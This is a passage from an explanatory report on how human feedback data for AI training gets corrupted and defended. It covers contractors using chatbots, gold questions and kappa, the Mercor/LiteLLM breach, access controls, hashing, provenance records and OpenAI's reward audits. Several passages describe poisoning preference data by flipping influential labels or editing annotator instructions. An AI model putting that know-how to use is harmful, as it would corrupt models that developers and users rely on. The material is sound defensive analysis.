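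More recent results vary greatly by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academics. Their detection rules flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants were in the United States and had approval rates above 98% from earlier work, so requiring a high approval rate did not keep flagged participants out.

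In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing reported seeing AI-written answers. The others either received none or didn't notice them. The 44 relied mostly on style to identify AI-written answers, and about a third of them had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Roughly one in seven had kept AI-written answers in their data without treating them differently.

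All four studies concern surveys or written text from crowdsourcing platforms. A managed workforce that rates chatbot answers under a contract could have a higher or much lower rate. The dismissals that Cox reports are not enough to determine which, because they include only the people whom reviewers caught. One worker in the *New Scientist* interviews, whom the magazine called Alice, said that only careless users get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

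### What gold questions catch

The cheapest standard check is a set of gold questions, whose answers the firm already knows. Suppose a test has 20 questions with two options each, and an annotator needs 16 correct answers to pass. Someone who is right with probability $p$ on each question passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

A person who chooses at random has a $p$ of 0.5 and a 0.6% chance of passing. A good annotator who is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance. The test therefore removes nearly all the random choosers, but also 17% of the good annotators.

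Lowering the pass mark to 14 would let through 98% of the good annotators, but also nearly 6% of those who answer at random. A better option is to give a second test to anyone who fails and dismiss only people who fail both. About 3% of the good annotators would then be dismissed, while 98.8% of the random answerers would still fail both tests.

These figures assume that annotators can't tell gold questions from ordinary tasks. Someone who recognises the 20 gold questions can answer them honestly, cheat on everything else and still pass 83% of the time, as often as a good annotator. This is a serious weakness on a large project, because if 10,000 people see the same 20 questions, some will discuss them. Cox reports that contractors already ask one another for advice in Slack channels. The firm therefore has to keep writing new gold questions and make them look like ordinary tasks.

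AI use makes gold questions even less useful. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time on questions with definite answers would pass the test 99.7% of the time. The firm would dismiss honest people for ordinary mistakes and keep contractors who use a chatbot.

Gold questions also work best when everyone can agree on the answer, as with a factual error. But Project Lily's reviewers don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware. They mainly judge tone and whether the reply answers the question. A firm can write gold questions about extreme cases, such as a reply full of emojis and praise, but an annotator who gets these right may still be careless about the closer cases that make up most of the work.

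### Measuring agreement

In duplicate labelling, the firm gives some tasks to two or more people and compares their answers, so it doesn't need to know the correct ones. Raw agreement can mislead, though, when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators check the same 100 replies for sycophancy and each flags ten. If both flag replies at random, they will agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), mostly because they leave the same replies unflagged.

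Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that. If two annotators each flag ten of 100 replies and seven of those are the same, they agree on 94 replies, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. For the random pair, who agree on 82% of replies, kappa is about zero. InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. If their choices were evenly balanced, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.45, which is higher than the random pair's despite the lower raw agreement. For ratings from one to seven, firms can use a weighted kappa, which treats a five and a six as a smaller disagreement than a one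 and a seven.

The next table compares the two checks. It uses the 20-question test above and assumes that honest annotators agree with one another 72.6% of the time on evenly balanced two-way choices.

| How the annotator works | Chance of passing the gold test | Expected agreements with an honest colleague on 50 shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly, and right 85% of the time | 83% | 36 |
| At random | 0.6% | 25 |
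| Reverses every judgement | Practically none | 14 |
| Honestly on gold questions, at random elsewhere | 83% | 25 |
| Honestly on gold questions, reversed elsewhere | 83% | 14 |
| Asks a chatbot that is right 95% of the time | 99.7% | Depends on how closely the chatbot's taste matches people's |

Duplicate labelling can expose people who have learned to spot the gold questions. Someone who sabotages every answer is easier to find than someone who chooses at random, because the saboteur's 14 agreements are further from the norm than the random chooser's 25. Someone who alternates between sabotage, random choice and honest work would take longer to find.

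Agreement statistics are much less effective at detecting contractors who use AI. Two annotators who use the same chatbot may agree on almost all of the 50 tasks, and a manager who rewards high agreement would give them more work. Unusually high agreement on matters of taste is as suspicious as low agreement. An annotator who disagrees with colleagues may just have uncommon preferences, so a firm that removes everyone with a low kappa will collect data that represents fewer kinds of people.

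The method also assumes that each account belongs to a different person. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. The paper interprets this as a possible sign of coordination, but it doesn't prove that identities were false, because relatives or colleagues can also share a connection. One person who controlled three accounts could supply all three votes on a pair and produce perfect agreement. The firm can reduce this risk by giving duplicate tasks only to accounts that don't share an address, a device or payment details.

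### Time records and second-level review

Firms can also record how long each task takes. An annotator who rates a long conversation after ten seconds probably hasn't read it. This is easy to check, but also easy to evade by waiting a few minutes before clicking. Experienced annotators may also be fast without cheating, so time records are best for choosing which work to review.

Some firms monitor the work more closely. A second worker in the *New Scientist* interviews, called Bob, had used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to catch others doing so. The firm's monitoring tool took screenshots at random moments, and in them Bob could see chatbots open in other tabs and even desktop folder names that revealed people were using AI. Screenshots are better evidence than writing style, but they miss a chatbot on a phone. On a project like Lily, they would also create a second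 collection of users' private conversations, which the firm would have to protect from intruders like those who breached Mercor in 2026.

Second-level review, in which experienced contractors check the work of others, works better for written feedback than for clicks. A reviewer can compare Lily's written summaries with the conversation to see whether the contractor understood it. To check a rating of five with no explanation, the reviewer has to judge the answer again from scratch.

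The ban on AI detectors is reasonable, because even a fairly accurate detector would flag many people who did not use AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of work are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the human-written work. It flags 90 AI-written pieces and 45 human-written ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. If only 20 pieces were AI-written, nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong.

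But human reviewers also make mistakes, and neither Cox nor Mercor gives their error rate. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example in Slack and ask whether it is AI-generated, the answer is usually yes. This shows that the reviewers are suspicious, but it is little evidence that they are right. The rule against explaining an accusation adds to the problem, since honest contractors can't defend their work if they don't know what looked wrong.

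A firm could test its reviewers with the same method it uses on annotators. It could have some people write feedback under supervision and a chatbot write feedback on the same conversations, then mix both into the reviewers' queue. This would show how much AI-written work the reviewers miss and how many people they wrongly accuse. The firm would also learn whether reviewers who once used AI themselves, as Bob did, are better at spotting it or more forgiving.

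### Pay, deadlines and changing instructions

Workers often blame their working conditions for the shortcuts. Alice told *New Scientist* that companies that want good data should offer good contracts, but that they pay very little and end projects without warning. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the firms that manage this work. In a survey of American data workers by the union CWA, only 23% had health insurance from their employer, and 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs.

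Low pay can't be the whole explanation. Project Lily reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, yet one of its reviewers called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The contractor who showed Cox a termination letter also said they got no joy from the work and didn't feel it contributed to society.

Deadlines are a more direct cause of bad labels. In Bansal's 2025 Guardian article *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, describes pressure to finish dozens of rating tasks a day, each within ten minutes. If a conversation takes 15 minutes to read properly, an annotator with a ten-minute limit has to skim it, guess or ask a chatbot. The time records will look normal even though the annotator didn't read the conversation properly.

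Insecure contracts also weaken the threat of dismissal, because contractors who expect a project to end next week have less to lose by being fired. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that in November 2025 Mercor told thousands of contractors that a project for Meta called Musen was over because of "project scope changes". More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, and several said they had recently heard it would last until the end of the year. Mercor then offered them a similar project for less money. A spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but declined to elaborate. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* says the Musen contractors were analysing videos from platforms such as Instagram and Facebook, so the episode is evidence about job security at Mercor, not about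 the quality of its preference labels.

Unclear instructions can lead even conscientious people to use AI. Carol, a third worker interviewed by *New Scientist*, began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income over a mistake. After that, it was easier to put everything through a chatbot. She now uses one model to invent scenarios for her tasks and another to create the accompanying files. Clearer guidelines, or a supervisor who answered questions, might have removed her original reason for using a chatbot.

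These accounts make it plausible that better conditions would produce better labels, but they come from a small number of people, some of whom were explaining their own rule-breaking. A firm could test this by giving randomly chosen teams longer deadlines or guaranteed hours, then comparing their agreement rates and scores on new gold questions with those of other teams. The firm would learn whether money improves labels more when spent on annotators' conditions or on checking their work.

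Changing guidelines can also make honest people look careless. Suppose a firm that has been asking its annotators to prefer a warm tone tells them on Wednesday to prefer a restrained one, and half the team misses the message. On prompts where tone decides the choice, the two halves will disagree almost every time. Kappa will fall, and a reviewer may conclude that someone is choosing at random. If the provenance record includes which version of the instructions each annotator was following, the firm can see that the disagreement began on Wednesday and separate the two sets of labels. Without that information, the firm could dismiss honest annotators and still leave contradictory labels in the data.

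## The Mercor breach and control of access to feedback data

Checking annotators' work does little good if an outsider can read the test questions or edit the labels afterwards. In March 2026 an intruder broke into Mercor, the contracting firm that organises Project Lily and supplies expert feedback to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Public accounts describe stolen data and mention no altered labels. Mercor has not explained what access the intruder had, so it is unclear whether they could have altered any.

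### How the intruder got in

The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised scanner, which let the attackers put malicious code into two new versions of LiteLLM.

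On the morning of 24 March, the first of these went up on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). But programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM millions of times a day. The code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. SC Media reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations, though CloudSEK says the figure needs independent verification.

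Mercor told its contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March. Removing the malicious package within the hour therefore did not end the intrusion, probably because the stolen credentials still worked.

### What the hackers claimed and what Mercor confirmed

By 1 April Mercor had confirmed the breach. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have the company's data. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) puts the amount claimed at hundreds of gigabytes, while the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Nobody has verified either figure. Mercor did not answer questions about the claim from Smalley, or from Nolan for *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*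 (2026).

Lapsus$ published a sample that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the sample shows that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but not how much. Nolan writes that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, although security researchers believed TeamPCP had begun working with the gang.

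Meta indefinitely paused all its work with Mercor, according to WIRED sources cited in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Anthropic also investigated, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports.

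On 25 June Mercor (2026) announced the results of its own investigation, for which it had hired outside specialists. It called the effect on customers "very limited", because many of them have contractors work on the customer's own platform. It also said the breach had affected sensitive information about only a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. One lawsuit alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* (2026). Forty thousand is 0.8% of five million, so both descriptions could be accurate.

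Outsiders can't check what the AI companies lost, because Mercor gave each customer its findings privately. Mercor does not seem to have lost much business over the breach. It says all frontier labs have increased their work with it since, which would include Meta if Mercor counts it as one. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

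### Reading feedback and changing it

Mercor's notice describes downloads, so the confirmed breach is one of confidentiality, meaning that unauthorized people could read the data. Mercor reported no alterations, which would be a breach of integrity, but it did not say whether its investigators compared the stored labels with earlier copies. An extortion gang has little reason to change labels secretly, since it makes its money by announcing what it has, but someone who bought the credentials might have had a reason to do so.

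An intruder who only reads feedback data can still damage later feedback. Gold questions can't check contractors' work once the contractors know them. A competitor can also learn from the annotator instructions what a laboratory wants its next model to do. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged price of $1 million for non-exclusive use of the Mercor data. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so the alleged price is less than one day's pay.

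Keeping labels on a customer's platform gives only partial protection. TechInformed notes that Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion, so contractors may discuss a customer's instructions in Mercor's systems even if they enter their labels elsewhere.

A stolen copy could also help an attacker plan a poisoning attack. The attacker could train a model on it and pick out the most influential pairs to mislabel, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did. But an attacker with only a copy would still need an accomplice among the annotators or write access to the dataset.

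An intruder with write access to the dataset could insert the 212 false labels from Rando and Tramèr's experiment with one command, without passing a screening test or doing honest work as cover. Changing the answers to the gold questions would be subtler, because the firm would dismiss honest annotators and keep those who made the errors the attacker wanted.

An intruder could also bias feedback by editing the annotators' instructions instead of the labels. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, another contracting firm, kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the files, and some were editable. Business Insider reviewed 85 of them. If an intruder added a sentence telling annotators to prefer confident answers, everyone who followed it in good faith would produce biased labels.

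### Meta's recordings of its own employees

Meta had a problem with access to its own training data less than three months after it paused work with Mercor. In April 2026 it had launched the Model Capability Initiative, which records keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements on the computers of employees in the United States (Quartz, 2026). Meta uses the recordings to train AI models, and they come from identifiable people, so they need similar protection to human feedback, even though they are not judgements on a model's answers.

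In June an employee discovered that anyone at Meta could read the collected data. HR Brew's *Meta's employee tracking AI tool put on hold after exposing sensitive data* says the exposed material included transcriptions, employees' conversations, performance data, and one person's tax and medical records. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026), citing Reuters, dates the discovery to 18 June and says Meta's first patch failed. Meta paused the programme on 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026).

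Meta had failed to restrict who could read the files, and no hacker was involved. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reports that earlier that month, after complaints from staff, Meta had let some employees request exemptions and allowed people to pause the recording for 30 minutes. Those changes reduced how much data Meta collected but did not restrict access to what it had already stored.

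Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. The reliability of that assurance depends on whether the company logged who opened the files.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program gets only the access that their job requires. A program that uses LiteLLM to send requests to language models needs keys to those models but not the password to a database of labels. If the password isn't on the computer that runs the program, malicious code in LiteLLM can't take it from there.

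Mercor has not said which credentials the malware found. If Lapsus$'s claims are true, the intruder got from one tool to source code, Slack messages and support tickets, which suggests the barriers between these systems were weak. ClaimDepot reports that one of the lawsuits accuses Mercor of failing to limit access, monitor its systems or encrypt data. These are allegations, but Mercor says its improvements since the breach include tighter network controls and round-the-clock monitoring.

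A contracting firm also needs separate credentials for each client, because its clients compete with one another. Mercor may soon have more competing clients. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company hopes to attract Chinese AI developers.

Credentials should also expire. If Mercor's had lasted only an hour, a thief who took them on 24 March could not have used them on 30 March, unless the malware was still running and collecting new ones. LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October 2026 because it had never revoked the key to an internal tool, which it had accidentally published in May. It had only removed the file containing the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the attacker used the key to obtain an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's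 code repositories. A token limited to one repository would have given the attacker less access.

The October version was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours before it was removed. A company could have avoided both malicious releases by waiting a day before installing any new version. That wait would also delay security fixes, so someone would need to be able to approve urgent ones.

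### Separate rights to submit, change and approve

Least privilege limits how much one account can reach. A developer can go further and make sure that no single account can put altered data into training. One way of dividing the rights would be:

| Person or program | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Tasks in their own queue | New judgements under their own account |
| Reviewer | Work assigned to them | Proposed corrections, with a reason |
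| Data engineer | Records for one project | New dataset versions, which start out unapproved |
| Approver | A proposed version and a list of its changes | Approval or refusal |
| Training program | Approved versions | Nothing in the dataset |

Suppose an intruder steals a data engineer's password and flips 212 labels in a dataset of 42,500. The training program won't use the new version until an approver accepts it. No approver can reread 42,500 conversations, but a list of changes would show 212 flipped labels with no matching reviewer corrections, which should be enough for the approver to reject the version.

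This comparison requires an earlier version. When a contracting firm delivers a new batch, every label is new, so the approver has to rely on sampling and on the annotator checks described in the previous section. Separation also takes time, and in a small team the same two people may end up approving each other's work without reviewing it. An administrator who can grant themselves every permission can bypass the separation entirely. Requiring a second administrator to confirm such changes removes most of that risk.

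### Append-only logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone edit or delete old ones. If a reviewer corrects a label from A to B, the log keeps the original A and adds an entry with the change, the time, the reviewer's account and the reason. An intruder who changes a label through the normal system leaves a similar entry. If the intruder bypasses that system and edits the database directly, the label no longer matches its history in the log.

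The log should also record each time someone reads data. An annotator might open 50 conversations in a day, so an account that opens 42,500 deserves immediate attention. A log of reads doesn't prevent theft, but it can trigger an alarm while the theft is under way and later help the firm tell each customer which files the intruder opened. For Meta, it would have been the most direct way to check whether employees had looked at their colleagues' data.

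The firm should send a copy of its log to a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't alter, because a log is unreliable if an intruder can rewrite it. A contracting firm and its client could each keep a copy, so that neither could change the record without the other noticing.

### What a hash can and cannot detect

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. A developer can therefore record the hash of each dataset version, calculate it again before training, and compare the two.

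A toy version shows how this works. Take five preference pairs with the labels A, B, A, A, B, and count A as 1 and B as 2. Start with $h_0 = 0$ and, for each label value $v_i$ in turn, calculate

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + v_i) \bmod 997$$

where "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The successive results are 1, 33, 27, 838 and 58, so the fingerprint is 58. If the third label is B instead of A, the fingerprint is 22.

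Now suppose that A is the honest answer for the third pair, and compare three histories:

| What happened | Labels at storage | Hash at storage | Labels at training | Hash at training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interfered | A B A A B | 58 | A B A A B | 58 | Match |
| An intruder changed the third label after storage | A B A A B | 58 | A B B A B | 22 | Mismatch |
| The annotator gave a false third label | A B B A B | 22 | A B B A B | 22 | Match |

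The intruder and the dishonest annotator produce the same training file. The hash reveals the intruder's change because the developer recorded the hash beforehand, but it can't reveal the annotator's false label, which was already in the file when the developer first calculated the hash. Hashing therefore protects against tampering in storage, but not against the contractors in the previous section or users who vote dishonestly.

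The toy formula has only 997 possible results, so an attacker could easily find a different set of labels with the same fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has $2^{256}$ possible results, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The hash must cover the prompts and answers as well as the labels, because swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the label's meaning without changing the label. The developer also has to store the hash where people who can edit the dataset can't reach it. Otherwise an intruder can change a label, calculate the new hash and replace the old one.

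Hashes can protect the log too. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. To hide the change, an intruder would have to recalculate every later entry, and the final hash would still differ from any copy the client had kept.

### The fields of a usable provenance record

To investigate a suspicious label, a developer has to follow it in both directions, back to the person who gave it and forward to the models that learned from it. The following fields would make that possible:

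| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Item number | Finding the same item in every system |
| Annotator's identifier, team and contracting firm | Finding other labels from the same source |
| Time of opening and submission | Spotting rushed work and labels from a suspect period |
| Source of the prompt and identifier of its writer | Checking that nobody judged their own prompt |
| Model and version behind each answer, and the order on screen | Detecting a bias towards one model or position |
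| Version of the instructions | Separating changed rules from careless work |
| Original judgement | Comparing it with the current label |
| Later changes, with the person, reason and approver | Finding unauthorised edits |
| Results of duplicate labelling and other checks | Deciding how far to trust the label |
| Filters that kept or removed the item | Detecting a filter that favours one kind of answer |
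| Dataset versions and their hashes | Establishing which files contain the item |
| Training runs and the weight of the data in each | Finding the models that may need retraining |

Many developers could fill in most of these fields automatically. The last field is easy to neglect because the team that trains the models may be separate from the one that buys the data. Without it, a developer who finds 200 poisoned labels can delete them but can't tell which released models were trained on them.

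The Mercor breach can illustrate how the records and hashes work together. A client might have a contract like Lambert's example, in which a firm delivers $500,000 worth of labels in six equal weekly batches. If the third batch arrived while the intruder had access, the client could recalculate the hashes of the first two and compare them with the hashes it recorded before 24 March. If they matched, nobody had altered those batches since then.

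A hash can't show whether the third batch was altered, because the intruder could have changed labels before the client calculated one. The client can use the recorded times to identify the affected labels and have other people judge them again, which would cost about $83,000 if the whole batch was labeled during the intrusion. For the remaining three batches, the client also needs to confirm that the instructions and gold questions are still the approved versions. Without hashes or dates, the client would have to either trust everything or pay for all six batches again.

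### Provenance and annotators' privacy

Detailed records give intruders more personal data to steal. By late April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The suits allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of people's computers. Some of this material could help a firm confirm that annotators are real people who do their own work, so the firm can't resolve the conflict between verification and privacy by treating all of it as unnecessary.

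The usual compromise is a pseudonymous identifier. Each label carries a code such as "annotator 4821", and the contracting firm keeps the list that connects codes to names in a separate system. The developer can find every label from annotator 4821, measure how often that person agrees with colleagues and remove their work if necessary. It needs the name only in rare cases, such as suspected sabotage, and can then ask the firm for it.

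The code should be a random number. Some organisations instead use a hash of the person's email address, which looks anonymous but offers little protection. Anyone with a list of five million addresses could hash them all within seconds on an ordinary computer and see which match. Storing the list of names next to the labels would also defeat the purpose, because one stolen password could open both.

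A random code does not make people anonymous. Exact working hours, a rare language and the style of someone's written critiques may be enough for a colleague to recognise them. A firm can reduce the risk by giving each client a different code for the same person and by deleting the link to the name after a fixed period. It can also store only the date and duration of each task, which would still let the developer see that somebody rated a long conversation in ten seconds. Rounding times to the nearest hour would also reduce the risk, but it would hide such fast ratings.

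If workers are pseudonymous, the developer also has to trust the contracting firm. If the firm reports that 40 codes belong to 40 people, the developer can't easily tell whether one person controls several of them. An outside auditor could compare the codes with identity documents at the firm's premises and give the developer only the result. The audit would cost money and let another party see the names, but the developer wouldn't have to hold copies of the documents.

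## OpenAI's audit of a reward that favoured creature words

Access controls keep outsiders away from feedback data, but a developer's own engineers must be able to change the reward signals. A mistake in those changes can spoil a model even if every label is correct. OpenAI has published accounts of two such mistakes. In 2019 a coding error made a model write the kind of text that annotators disliked most. In 2026 the company traced ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style.

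### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful tone. Annotators working through Scale AI chose the happiest of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. For a continuation $y$ of an excerpt $x$, the language model then received the reward

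$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, presumably because reversing the whole formula pays the model for drifting away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty formula, but the behaviour they describe fits

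$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty still kept the model's English fluent, while the reversed score pushed it towards the worst continuations. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent.

Suppose the reward model scores explicit text 4 points below ordinary text and β is 0.5 (both figures are invented). Under ideal training, the correct formula divides the odds of explicit text by about 3,000, while the faulty formula multiplies them by the same amount. A model that wrote explicit text once in 1,000 attempts before training with the faulty formula would write it about three-quarters of the time afterwards.

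More honest labels would not have helped. In some of the experiments, the team kept retraining the reward model on annotators' judgements of the current model's output during training. The safeguard that Ziegler and colleagues propose suggests that the faulty run worked this way. If so, annotators saw more and more explicit text, and whenever they chose something milder, the reward model got better at identifying what the faulty code would reinforce.

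The annotators could not stop the run, and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which a factory worker can pull to halt the production line, so that any annotator could stop a training run that was going wrong.

### How OpenAI noticed the goblins

The second fault was much harder to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked staff to include both in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

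OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It gives no absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how often users saw the word "goblin". Ordinary tests could miss such a change. If, hypothetically, one answer in 10,000 contained the word before the launch, a test with 1,000 questions would probably find no goblins either before or after it. In a million answers, the count would rise from about 100 to 275, far too large a rise to be chance, but someone would still have to think of counting that word.

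Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they clustered among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The Nerdy system prompt described a playful mentor and called for "playful use of language", so some whimsy was to be expected. OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the mentions of creatures because they seemed to increase from one release to the next.

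### Comparing answers to the same task

During reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare the scores that reward signals gave to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores they gave to answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it consistently scored the answers with creature words higher.

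OpenAI does not publish a formula, but a simple version would calculate, for each signal and each task,

$$\text{uplift} = \text{average score with the word} - \text{average score without it}$$

and then average the uplift over all the tasks in a dataset. An invented example shows why the answers have to come from the same task. Suppose that a creature word makes no difference to the score on either of these tasks:

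| Task | Answers with "goblin" | Answers without | Average score of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story for a fantasy game | 90 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Explain a tax form | 10 | 90 | 0.4 |

An auditor who pooled all 200 answers would find an average score of 0.76 for those with the word and 0.44 for those without it. The signal would appear to favour goblins, but it only gives higher scores to game stories, which mention goblins more often. Within each task, the average score is the same with or without the word.

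The Nerdy reward had a positive uplift for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This figure is the share of datasets, not the share of individual comparisons that the answer with the creature word won. A dataset counts as positive however small the average advantage is, and OpenAI gives neither the size of the uplift nor the number of datasets.

The number of datasets matters because the audit covered more than one signal. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If creature words had no effect on a signal, at least 16 of 21 independent datasets would still come out positive about 1.3% of the time. An audit of 50 such signals would wrongly flag at least one about half the time. With 32 positive datasets out of 42, chance would be a much weaker explanation. OpenAI also had separate evidence from real use, where the mentions clustered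 in the personality that this reward was meant to encourage, so a coincidence is unlikely.

However, answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the style around it. An auditor could replace "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and score it again. If the score fell, that would suggest the reward favoured the word itself. If it stayed the same, removing goblins from the training data would leave the preference for the playful style intact, and another verbal tic might take their place.

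### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often mentions occurred during training, both with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 4%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.04%. A habit can therefore spread beyond the Nerdy personality even while most mentions remain within it.

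OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the high-scoring answers contain a creature word, so the model produces more answers with such words. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and the next round of training makes the words more common still. OpenAI was already using model-written answers this way by May 2025, when it described fine-tuning on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

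This loop can turn a negligible preference into a noticeable one. Suppose the word "goblin" adds 0.05 to the reward, β is 0.1, and one answer in 10,000 contains the word before training. Ideal training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. If every new model started from clean data, each would finish with the word in about 1.65 answers per 10,000. If each instead inherited the previous model's rate, the fifth would finish at about 12 per 10,000. The figures and the assumption of complete inheritance are invented.

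Training a model on its own answers does not always amplify its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that sycophancy barely changed when a model trained on its own answers without any selection, but increased under four methods that scored answers or chose among them. This is consistent with OpenAI's loop, in which a biased reward had already shaped the answers.

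OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained on cleaned data, so the search doesn't show how much of the later increase these examples caused.

#### Spread without reused answers

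A habit can also spread directly from one prompt to another. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case by fine-tuning two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". In some runs, they also penalised changes to the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt.

| Model | Extra penalty | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
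|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

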